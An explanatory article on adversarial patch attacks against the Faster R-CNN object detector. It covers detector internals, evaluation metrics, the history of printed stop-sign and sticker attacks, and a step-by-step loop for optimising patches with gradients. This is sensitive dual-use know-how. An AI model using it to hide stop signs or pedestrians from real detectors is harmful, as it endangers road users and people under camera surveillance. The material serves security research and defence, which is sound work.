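# Adversarial patches and the Faster R-CNN object detector

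## What is an adversarial patch, and how does Faster R-CNN find objects?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of an image or object, that an attacker has optimised to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view. The attacker can paste it into a digital photograph or print it as a sticker on an ordinary colour printer. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) described the technique for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Object detectors instead draw a box around each object they find and label each box, which is why surveillance systems and self-driving cars use them.

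*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the detector of that name, which works in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that may hold an object, and another part classifies them. Researchers have attacked the detector with patches since 2018. The effects a patch can have depend on how the two stages interact.

### Patches and their relatives

The older kind of adversarial attack changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. If $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ the altered one, the attacker accepts the limit $\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, meaning that no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. A patch attack swaps this limit for another one. The attacker may use any colour at all, but only inside a chosen region. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object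 Detection*, write the patched image as

$$x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m,$$

where $z$ is the patch, $m$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch replaces what was there, and nothing of the original shows through.

A patch is much more practical for an attacker, who only has to put it in front of the camera. Altering every pixel of a street scene requires changing the image after the camera captures it and before it reaches the model. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) rules out physical versions of the small all-pixel attacks on detectors. That is a little too strong as a general rule, since Brown and colleagues cite experiments in which printed adversarial images still fooled classifiers. But those experiments involved printing the entire picture, which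 an attacker can't do with a real street.

A full-surface pattern is similar to a patch but covers most or all of an object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried both on stop signs, using a poster that covered the whole sign and stickers forming two bars that left the rest of the sign visible. Other researchers have tiled optimised patterns over whole garments. The two kinds should be considered separately because a poster lets the attacker control every pixel that the camera records of the object, while a patch has to outweigh the normal appearance of the parts it leaves uncovered, which make up most of the object.

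Patches also differ in how many images they have to work on. The attacker optimises a universal patch over a whole training set so that it works on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. A single-image patch is made for one photograph and need not work on others. Universal patches are harder to make, and Brown and colleagues note that they have to be much larger. A printed sticker calls for a universal patch because the attacker cannot know what the camera will record.

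Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show which direction to change each pixel of the patch in order to increase the model's error most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. The attacker can instead optimise the patch on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. The attacker can also send the target model thousands of trial images and adjust the patch according to the scores it returns.

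The literature uses "black-box" and "white-box" loosely. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the first well-known patch attack on Faster R-CNN, computes its patch from a detector's own gradients but calls the method black-box because the patch can transfer to other detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists the same attack as white-box, which is the better label for its main results.

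Finally, a test may be digital or physical. In a digital test, software writes the patch into image files, so the detector receives exactly the pixel values that the attacker computed. In a physical test, someone prints the patch, places it in a scene and films it. Distance, viewing angle and lighting change how the patch appears on camera. Printing also changes its colours. Eykholt and colleagues point out that printers cannot produce some screen colours and do not reproduce the others faithfully. A digital result is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well a printed patch will work than to a prediction of it.

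### What the attacker may aim for

Unlike a classifier, which can only go wrong by giving the wrong label, a detector can fail in several ways. A patch that causes one kind of failure may not cause another.

In a disappearance attack, the detector misses an object that is present. Eykholt and colleagues formalise this for a stop sign as lowering the highest "stop sign" probability of any box in the scene until it drops below the confidence threshold, the score under which the detector discards a box. In a creation attack, the detector reports an object that is absent, such as a stop sign where there is only a sticker on a wall. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, call much the same pair "hiding" and "appearing". A third possibility is relabelling, where the detector still draws a box around the sign but labels it as something else.

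The most ambitious goal is to suppress every detection in the scene. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pursued this goal with a patch that need not touch the objects it is meant to hide. The targeted version of Liu and colleagues' attack has a similar goal, except that the detector should still report the patch itself. Saha and colleagues had the narrower goal of using a patch in the corner of the image to hide one category, such as pedestrians, without affecting the others. They argue that missing real pedestrians is more dangerous for a self-driving car than detecting imaginary ones. That seems right for a single encounter, but a car that keeps braking for phantom stop signs is also unsafe.

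### One image through Faster R-CNN

Take a photograph that measures 1,000 by 600 pixels after rescaling, the example Ren and colleagues use.

**Shared features.** A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, turns the photograph into a coarse grid of features. With the network VGG-16, which has 13 such layers, neighbouring grid positions lie 16 pixels apart in the image. That gives a grid of about 60 by 40, or 2,400 positions, each with a list of 512 numbers that describe the texture and shape around it. Both later stages use this grid, and sharing it made the detector fast. Proposing regions takes only about 10 of the 198 milliseconds spent on each image, while an older hand-designed method took about 1.5 seconds for the same step.

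**Anchors.** At each of the 2,400 positions the detector places nine preset boxes, the anchors. They come in three sizes, with areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels, and in three shapes: square, twice as wide as high, and twice as high as wide. The tall anchor of the middle size, for instance, measures about 181 by 362 pixels. The total is

$$60 \times 40 \times 9 = 21{,}600$$

anchors, which Ren and colleagues round to 20,000.

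**The region proposal network.** A small network slides over the feature grid and computes two things for each anchor. One is an objectness score, the estimated probability that the anchor holds an object of any kind as opposed to background. The other is a set of four corrections that move and stretch the anchor to fit the object better. If the anchor has centre $x_a$ and width $w_a$, and the corrected box has centre $x$ and width $w$, the horizontal corrections are

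$$t_x = \frac{x-x_a}{w_a}, \qquad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a},$$

and the vertical ones have the same form. With an anchor 256 pixels wide, $t_x = 0.1$ shifts the box about 26 pixels to the right, and $t_w = 0.2$ widens it to about 313 pixels. The corrected boxes are the region proposals.

**Pruning.** Most of the 21,600 proposals are near-copies of one another, so the detector thins them out with non-maximum suppression (NMS). It measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 50 pixels sideways, share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. With a shift of 10 pixels, it is 0.82. NMS goes through the proposals from the highest score down and deletes any box that has an IoU above 0.7 with a box it has already kept. About 2,000 proposals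 remain. When the detector is in use, only the 300 with the highest scores go on to the next stage.

The second stage is an earlier detector from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), designed to take proposals from an outside source. Its pooling step divides the part of the feature grid under each proposal into 7 by 7 cells and keeps only the largest value of each feature in each cell. A distant pedestrian and a nearby bus therefore produce blocks of numbers of the same size, which the next layers require.

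**Class and box.** The last layers use each block to compute a probability for every object class, a probability for "background", and four box corrections for every object class. On a dataset with 20 classes, that makes 21 probabilities and 80 corrections per proposal. A second round of NMS removes duplicates within each class, and the confidence threshold removes weak detections. The pictures in Ren and colleagues' paper show only boxes with a score of at least 0.6. A street photograph that began with 21,600 anchors might end with four boxes around two cars, a person and a bicycle.

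Training this system involves four losses, numerical penalties for error that training drives down. Two belong to the region proposal network. An anchor counts as positive if its IoU with a real object exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that object better. It counts as negative if its IoU with every object is below 0.3, and the anchors in between play no part. The joint loss is

$$-\frac{1}{256}\sum_{a \in S} \log q_a \; + \; \frac{10}{2400}\sum_{a \in S^{+}} R(a).$$

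Here $S$ is the sample of 256 anchors that each training step draws from one image, and $S^{+}$ is the set of positive anchors in $S$. The first sum is the objectness loss, where $q_a$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label for anchor $a$ ("object" or "background"). The second sum is the box loss, where $R(a)$ grows with the gap between the four corrections the network computes and those that would produce the correct box. This sum excludes background anchors because they have no correct box. The divisor 2,400 is the approximate number of grid positions, and the factor 10 gives the two sums roughly equal weight.

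The other two losses belong to the second stage and have the same structure. For a proposal whose true class is $u$, with $u=0$ for background, the classification loss is $-\log p_u$, where $p_u$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. For real objects the box loss adds up, over the four corrections, the function

$$\mathrm{smooth}_{L_1}(d) = \begin{cases} 0.5\,d^2 & \text{if } |d|<1\\ |d|-0.5 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

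where $d$ is the error in one correction. The function grows only linearly for large errors, so a few badly placed boxes cannot dominate training. All four losses depend on the pixels of the image as well as on the weights of the network, and this is the opening that white-box attackers use.

### Why one box is not enough

Suppose a square object 256 pixels on a side sits exactly on one of the grid positions. Then 13 anchors overlap it with an IoU above 0.7, and 151 with an IoU above 0.5. Box corrections can also turn anchors that began as a worse fit into good proposals. The detector finds the object if even one good proposal survives with a confident label, so hiding the object requires every candidate to fail, through a low objectness score, a low rank, or a wrong class in the second stage.

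Creating a false object is therefore easier than making a real one disappear, because creation needs only one box to succeed, while disappearance needs every box on the object to fail. Relabelling is complicated by the final NMS, which treats each class separately, so a confident "bird" box does not delete the "stop sign" box underneath it. If an attacker turns most of the sign's boxes into birds but misses one, the detector reports a bird and a stop sign in the same place.

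Liu and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, but they describe the roughly 20,000 regions as regions for classification. These are the anchors that the first stage scores as object or background, and at most 300 proposals reach the classifier. The attacker's problem is therefore smaller than changing 20,000 classifications, and it has two parts, because a patch can target the scores and ranking in the first stage or the class in the second.

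### How a patch could affect an object it does not touch

Lee and Kolter aim to spoil detection with a patch that lies away from the objects, as do Saha and colleagues. This is less intuitive than a sticker on a stop sign spoiling the detection of that sign. In Faster R-CNN, it could work in two ways.

One is the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given feature or score. In the VGG-16 version, each objectness score depends on a window 228 pixels wide. A patch 40 pixels wide, well away from the image border, falls at least partly inside the windows of about 17 by 17 grid positions, so it can change the scores of some 2,600 anchors. Most of those anchors are not centred on the patch, and many lie over other things. In the second stage, each pooled feature depends on a window of about 196 pixels, so a patch nearly 100 pixels outside a proposal can still alter the classifier's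 input. Girshick observes that a region's receptive field often spans the entire image, as it will when the region is large.

This route has limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence inside the window falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and that the part with real influence is only a fraction of the nominal width. An optimised patch may have more effect through weak connections than ordinary image content does, but it has no effect where there is no connection. With VGG-16, a small patch in one corner cannot change the objectness of a small object in the opposite corner. Deeper networks have wider windows. Saha and colleagues say the window covers the whole image in detectors such as YOLO, and they ran their own experiments on YOLOv2.

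The other route is competition between proposals, which can work at any distance. Only 300 proposals go forward, so if a patch raised the scores of enough boxes around itself, they could fill the list and push out a car on the far side of the picture without changing the car's features. Liu and colleagues designed their attack to make the patch the only region that the first stage takes for an object. NMS makes this harder because it removes near-duplicate boxes, so the patch has to raise the scores of boxes that differ in size and position. But NMS with a limit of 0.7 cannot remove the distant car directly, since no box around the patch overlaps it that much. In the second stage, probabilities add up to 1 across the classes of each proposal, not across proposals, so a high score for the patch doesn't lower the score of a car that made the list.

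An experiment that Ren and colleagues ran for other reasons gives some idea of how much damage disrupting the ranking step can do. They ignored the objectness scores and picked proposals at random. Accuracy, on a scale of 100, fell from 56.8 to 51.4 with 300 proposals and from 55.1 to 44.6 with 100. To do more damage than random selection, an attack that works through the ranking has to systematically push the proposals for real objects off the list.

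### How researchers score detectors and attacks

A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the real object enough, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, because the detector reports more boxes, both correct and incorrect.

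Average precision (AP) combines the two for one class. Its simplest form is computed by sorting all detections by score, adding up the precision at each correct detection, and dividing by the number of real objects. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

Suppose the test images hold four cars. Without a patch, the detector reports five "car" boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The first, second and fourth are correct, and one car goes unfound. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so AP is $(1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69$. Now compare two different patches:

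| Case | Boxes from highest to lowest score | AP | Found cars that the patch hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.69 | none |
| Patch adds three false cars with score 0.99 | wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.27 | 0 of 3 |
| Patch hides two of the cars | right, wrong, wrong | 0.25 | 2 of 3 |

The two patches lower AP by almost the same amount, but with the first one the detector still finds every car it found before. To measure only lost objects, Saha and colleagues removed false detections at the patch's own location before computing mAP. Most studies do not do this, so a low mAP under attack is weak evidence that the detector missed objects unless the study also reports what happened to the correct boxes.

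Attack success rate measures an attack's effect more directly, as the share of images or video frames in which the attack reached its stated goal. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) divides the number of frames in which the attack fools the detector by the total number of frames, and Eykholt and colleagues also report shares of frames. But the goal varies between studies. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, counts a "fooling event" whenever the detector reports an object that overlaps the patch. This is a creation criterion, so a success rate based on it doesn't measure how well a patch hides pedestrians. The rate also depends on the denominator. In the last row of the table, the attack hid two of the three cars that the detector would otherwise have found, a success rate of 67%. Counting all undetected cars would give three of four, or 75%, but this would credit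 the patch with a car that the detector missed anyway.

Whether a patch hides an object can depend on the detector's confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues give 0.25 as the default for YOLOv2 and mention a setting of 0.1 for their experiments. If a patch lowers a stop sign's score to 0.2, the sign goes undetected at the default threshold but is still detected at 0.1. The threshold also affects mAP. Lee and Kolter's YOLOv3 detector, with no attack, scored 55.4 at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3 at 0.1 and 40.9 at 0.5, a total drop of more than 14 points.

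Most of the test images come from two collections of labelled photographs. Pascal VOC 2007, the smaller one, has about 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing, in 20 classes including person, car, bicycle and sofa. COCO has 80 classes, and *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) gives its size as 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects, an average of 7.7 per image. The usual VOC score counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. COCO's standard score averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it rewards boxes that fit the object more exactly.

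The original Faster R-CNN, with VGG-16, scored 69.9 mAP on VOC 2007, and 73.2 with additional VOC training images. On COCO it scored 42.7 by the VOC rule and 21.9 by COCO's own rule. So a drop "to 20 mAP" may mean a ruined detector or an almost intact one, depending on the dataset and the rule. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) adds that custom implementations of these metrics can differ from the official COCO software even when the names match.

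### YOLO, and where Faster R-CNN stands now

Many results on patches come from one-stage detectors, above all the YOLO family, which have no separate proposal step. The original design, in *You Only Look Once* (2015), divides the image into a grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. In a single pass, it predicts a few boxes with confidence scores, plus class probabilities, for each cell. The first version used a 7 by 7 grid with two boxes per cell, or 98 boxes per image. YOLOv2, as Eykholt and colleagues ran it, used a 19 by 19 grid with five boxes per cell, or 1,805. An attacker of YOLO therefore faces fewer boxes than with Faster R-CNN and has no list of 300 proposals to crowd, but must lower a score that multiplies box confidence by class probability. The two designs can fail at different points, so a result on one may not hold for the other.

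One-stage detectors were originally promoted as faster, and two-stage detectors as more accurate. Ren and colleagues used their own components to build a one-stage imitation of an older detector, and it scored 53.9 on VOC 2007, compared with 58.7 for the two-stage version. The accuracy gap has since shrunk considerably, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which still presents the two designs as the main families of detectors.

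The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025) gave the Faster R-CNN paper its Test of Time Award, for papers published ten years earlier, and counted more than 56,700 citations. The accompanying talk, *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), traced later work from one-stage detectors to DETR, which brought the transformer architecture to detection, and then to the general-purpose Segment Anything Model. Engineers starting a new product today have many newer detectors to choose from, but Faster R-CNN remains a standard target in patch research. Zheng and colleagues included it among the 11 detectors in their 2025 benchmark.

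## Where did patches come from, and why did the first ones fail against detectors?

One forerunner of the adversarial patch was the printed eyeglass frames that Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described in *Accessorize to a Crime* in October 2016. The frames made face-recognition networks mistake the wearer for somebody else. The team chose glasses because subtler changes would not survive printing. On a computer, they could fool a network every time by changing the pixels of a face by an average of only 1.7 out of 255. But when they printed such a pattern and scanned it back in, the pixels were off by an average of 22.9, an error large enough that it would have ruined the attack. A physical attack needed strong colours in a place where bystanders would not find them odd.

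The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image and cost about 22 cents a pair to print. To colour them, the researchers drew plain frames onto photographs of the wearer and adjusted their pixels step by step, either to lower the network's confidence in the right name or to raise its confidence in a chosen wrong one. At every step they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, since glasses move on the face. They also penalised abrupt colour changes, which cameras record poorly, and colours that their printer could not produce.

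Three of the authors wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. All three avoided recognition in at least 80% of their photographs. Posing as a particular person was harder. Four of the six attempts worked in about 88% of photographs or more, and the other two in about 16%. The conditions were also mild, with the wearers standing at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and keeping a neutral expression. One of them could not fool the smaller network at all until he switched to frames that covered 10% of the image. The authors suspect that this was because he was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, so wearing any glasses made the network more likely to identify him.

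### The toaster sticker

These frames worked for one face, in one position. Brown and colleagues wanted a pattern that anyone could print and put anywhere. They optimised a round sticker while pasting it into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). They aimed to make a classifier label the picture "toaster" whatever else was in it.

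Brown and colleagues used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They optimised one patch against all five together and others against a single model or, for the transfer test, against four. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster, a sensible choice because "toaster" is a correct label when a toaster fills half the image. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test images and counted the "toaster" labels. The optimised patches produced far more of these labels than the ordinary picture did. A version disguised with tie-dye colours and a peace sign kept much of its effect.

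Brown and colleagues then tested a printed copy of the patch. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box test, since VGG-16 was one of the models used to train the patch. They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a phone app whose model they had no access to, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the image. Brown and colleagues suggest that the sticker worked less well on the app because they hadn't restricted the patch to printable colours, a restriction Sharif and colleagues had used. That can't be the whole explanation, since the sticker that fooled VGG-16 was printed without that restriction too. The change of model probably mattered at least as much.

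"Adversarial Patch" argues that a classifier learns to look for the most salient item because it has to choose one label for a photograph that may show several things, and that the patch works by being more salient than any real object. This is consistent with how classifiers assign probabilities. The class probabilities for an image add up to 1, so a toaster at 99% leaves at most 1% for the banana, even when the banana is in plain view. The patch can therefore change the label without hiding the banana, as long as it makes the toaster class score higher.

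Brown and colleagues predicted from this that an object detector should label the patch a toaster without changing its detections in the rest of the scene. This is plausible for Faster R-CNN because it scores each proposal separately.

Liu and colleagues checked this in 2018, before presenting their own patch for detectors. They put the toaster patch into a scene with several objects, and Faster R-CNN still found and correctly labelled every object. This supports the second half of the prediction, but they show only one scene and give no success rate. They do not say whether the detector also detected a toaster. The detectors in their main experiments could not have done so, because they were trained on Pascal VOC, which has no toaster class.

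The check does not distinguish between two possible reasons for the failure. The patch was made using classifiers and never adjusted to Faster R-CNN's weights, so it may have failed for the same reason it did poorly on the phone app. Or it may have failed because a detector judges many boxes separately, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues give. But there was no reason to expect even a patch that transferred perfectly to hide the other objects, since Brown and colleagues never optimised it for that. In detector terms, Liu and colleagues judged the toaster sticker, a creation attack, as a disappearance attack.

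### The stop-sign dispute

The toaster sticker appeared in December 2017. Researchers had by then spent half a year arguing about whether printed patterns could fool detectors at all, using stop signs for their tests.

The dispute began in July 2017, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial examples posed little threat to self-driving cars. A car approaching a stop sign records it from many distances and angles. If an altered sign fools the detector from only some of them, the car can take a majority vote over recent video frames and still stop.

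To test this, they used three standard attacks to alter photographs of stop signs so that YOLO would miss them. They allowed much larger pixel changes than usual, to give the attacks a good chance. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the most effective attack worked fairly well, with YOLO finding 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones. At a metre and a half, it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. The group also attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right.

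The experiment is good evidence against the attacks it used, but those attacks compute a pattern for one image from one viewpoint, and nothing in the method encourages the pattern to work from any other. The test at a metre and a half is also weak because YOLO missed most of the ordinary signs. Lu and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called their attack on YOLO "not ideal" because it also targeted parts of the detector's output that had nothing to do with stop signs, and they left open whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions.

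Within days, Athalye (2017) gave part of the answer in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI. Athalye conceded that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier labelled one picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but labelled it as a cat again after a zoom of 0.2%. When Athalye optimised the picture over random changes of size, angle and position, the classifier mislabelled it under all of them. This weakened the argument that changing viewpoints defeat adversarial images, though only for a classifier.

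That summer, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered real stop signs to make a classifier label them "speed limit 45". They photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A faded-looking poster over the whole sign succeeded from all 15 positions, and so did four black and white rectangles stuck onto a real sign. Stickers spelling "LOVE HATE" succeeded from 10 of them. In a later test from a moving car, black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8% of video frames.

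The target was again a classifier, this time a small network trained on LISA, a dataset of American road signs. The researchers cropped each photograph to the sign and shrank it before giving it to the network. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos, uncropped, and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the sign in every photograph. In the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones, and Faster R-CNN did better than YOLO, especially on small, distant signs. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they considered the effect too strong to need statistics.

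Their explanation rests on the cropping. If someone cuts out a sign neatly and resizes it, the sign always fills the frame in the same way, and most of the effect of distance and angle disappears. The resulting images were also tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels, so a few stickers could change a large share of what the classifier received. A detector has to find its own boxes, and it places them imprecisely. A box of the right size still reaches the usual IoU limit of 0.5 when it sits a third of the sign's width to one side:

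$$\frac{1-\tfrac13}{1+\tfrac13} = 0.5.$$

A pattern that fools a detector must work wherever the bounding box falls and whatever background it includes. Lu and colleagues added that nobody needs a classifier for neatly cropped road signs, so fooling one is no threat in itself.

They were right that success against a cropped classifier is weak evidence about detectors. But like the toaster sticker test, this one changed two things at once, because Faster R-CNN has a different structure from the small classifier and is also a separate network trained on different data. The signs might have failed against another classifier too. The original effect was real, since *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reproduced the rectangle attack on the same network with 95.6% success. But later work suggests that this network was easy to fool. In drive-by tests on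 six sign classifiers, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that models trained on LISA were generally easier to fool, probably because the dataset is small.

The two groups seem to have been on good terms. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues supplied full-resolution videos and comments for the critique, and replied in their own paper that detectors were outside its scope. Lu and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet built a physical object that fooled a detector, but wrote that they did "not claim that detectors are necessarily immune".

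### The first printed signs against Faster R-CNN

Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of that critique's four authors, built their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, targeting Faster R-CNN directly and optimising over many viewpoints.

They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five varied frames from each video. Twelve videos served for optimisation, five for deciding when to stop, and five for testing. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand. The corners determine how a flat pattern has to stretch and tilt to fit the sign in that frame, so software could paint one pattern onto the sign in all of them, adjusted for brightness. The attack then minimised

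$$\Phi(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B_i(T)} s(b),$$

where $T$ is the pattern, $N$ is the number of frames, $B_i(T)$ is the set of boxes that Faster R-CNN labels "stop sign" in frame $i$ once the pattern is in place, and $s(b)$ is the stop-sign score of box $b$. Lowering the highest score instead of the mean worked slightly less well. Large steps stalled the optimisation, so each step changed a pixel's colour values by the smallest possible amount, and a run could take thousands of steps.

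This produced three signs. The first had no limits on its appearance. For the second, the researchers added a penalty for straying from a normal stop sign. They stopped both runs once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the validation frames. The third sign also had the penalty, but they ran the optimisation much longer, and its final pattern was the most extreme. When software painted the signs into video frames, all three fooled Faster R-CNN in most frames. It detected the first in 1 of 110 frames, the second in 10 of 110 and the third in 1 of 40.

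Lu and colleagues then printed the patterns, fixed them to a real sign and drove past it. The table below totals their frame counts across three distances and two levels of brightness, with trees or open sky behind the sign. For comparison, they counted how often the detector found an ordinary stop sign.

| Printed sign | Found, trees behind | Ordinary sign, trees | Found, sky behind | Ordinary sign, sky |
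|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 of 81 | 80 of 81 | 62 of 104 | 29 of 106 |
| Second | 26 of 79 | 34 of 37 | 60 of 122 | 43 of 122 |
| Third | 13 of 77 | 71 of 77 | 65 of 132 | 80 of 128 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the first two signs fooled the detector only occasionally and that the third was more effective, though they say poor contrast with the tree behind it may have helped. The counts support this explanation. Faster R-CNN found the third sign in 17% of frames in front of trees. Against the sky, it found the sign in 49% of frames, and in 48 of 51 at close range.

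The detector found the ordinary stop sign in front of trees in 92% of frames, so trees alone do not hide a stop sign. But a dark, heavily altered print may blend into foliage where a red sign doesn't, which would be camouflage more than an attack on the network. Testing a print with an equally strong random pattern would have helped to tell the two apart. The comparison with ordinary signs is also rough, because those measured 20 inches across and the printed ones 30. The size difference probably helps explain why the detector found the first two printed signs more often than the ordinary sign against the sky.

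The paper's claim to the first adversarial examples that fool a detector holds at most for physical ones. Lu and colleagues had themselves fooled YOLO digitally in July. In March 2017, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) had already cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 69.1 to 5.9 with faint changes to whole images, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. When they shuffled the same changes at random, mAP stayed at 68.7, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes and not from noise in general.

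Xie and colleagues also found that an attack on the proposals for the original image could fail because the altered image produced new proposals, which the network still classified correctly. They solved this by attacking about 3,000 overlapping proposals per image instead of 300, so that any new box would lie close to one they had already attacked. Shifting boxes therefore make an attack harder, but an attacker can plan for them, at least when free to alter every pixel.

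### Small stickers on a detector

All three printed signs were full-surface patterns. Lu and colleagues also tried confining the changes to a fixed region of the sign, which would now count as a patch. Even with extreme colours and very many steps, this only sometimes hid distant signs in digital tests, and never those at medium or close range. On a version of Faster R-CNN built to find faces, a patch on the face failed completely. They concluded that the box-prediction step "acts as a form of natural defense".

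That was a lot to infer from one method's failure, and contrary evidence appeared the same month. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised two coloured bars against YOLOv2 and stuck them on a real stop sign. In their video, YOLO detected the sign only once the camera was close, which they thought was probably too late for a car to brake. A majority vote over frames would not help, because most of the early frames are wrong. The same stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in "many of the video frames", although they didn't report how many.

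The two groups now largely agreed on how hard it was to fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they process the whole scene and can use its context. They had to optimise their detector stickers for a wider range of simulated conditions than their classifier stickers, and the detector stickers had to work wherever the sign appeared in the picture.

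## How is a patch optimised against Faster R-CNN?

The signs and stickers that fooled detectors in 2017 were optimised against a detector over many views of the object. Later patch attacks on Faster R-CNN use the same basic optimisation loop. They differ mainly in the loss, which is the number the loop raises or lowers. The choice of loss determines which stage of the detector is attacked.

### The loop

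The attacker needs the detector's weights, which stay fixed throughout, and a set of ordinary photographs. The loop runs as follows:

1. Fill the patch with random pixel values between 0 and 1, the range from no colour to full intensity.
2. Pick a photograph at random, along with a random position, size, angle and brightness for the patch.
3. Paste the patch into the photograph.
4. Run the detector on the result.
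5. Compute the loss from the detector's output.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch pixels.
7. Move each patch pixel a small step in the direction that helps the attack.
8. Clip the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
9. Go back to step 2 with a new photograph, until the loss stops improving.

Brown and colleagues write the pasting step as $A(p,x,l,t)$, the patch application operator. It applies a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch $p$, then overwrites the image $x$ at location $l$ with the result.

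Gradients can pass backwards through this operator because pasting is simple arithmetic. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that each pixel of a rendered pattern is a weighted sum of the pattern's own pixels plus a constant. If the pasted image is $Mp + b$, where the matrix $M$ holds the weights and $b$ holds the background, then

$$\nabla_p L = M^{\top}\, \nabla_{\text{image}} L.$$

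The gradient is first computed through the detector for the whole image, and $M^{\top}$ then maps the patch's part of it back to the corresponding patch pixels. The rest of the photograph has no weight in $M$ and never changes. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, stress that every random transformation must let the gradient pass back through it. To avoid needing labelled photographs, they first ran the detector on clean images and then placed the patch relative to the boxes it reported, so any video from the place under attack could be used for training.

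The amount of computation depends on how general the patch has to be. For a universal patch against YOLOv3, Lee and Kolter ran 300,000 iterations. They started with a step size of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and gradually reduced it to about one level. Because the optimisation can get stuck in poor solutions, they ran it from five random starting patches and kept the best result. A patch for a single photograph at a known position needs far less computation. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a study of defences, used 200 steps of size 0.01 against Faster R-CNN.

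### From a classifier's objective to a detector's

For the toaster sticker, Brown and colleagues solved

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the class the attacker has chosen. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random images, transformations and locations, and averaging over images is what makes the patch universal. For a disguised version they added the constraint $\|p-p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty < \varepsilon$, which keeps every pixel close to a chosen starting picture.

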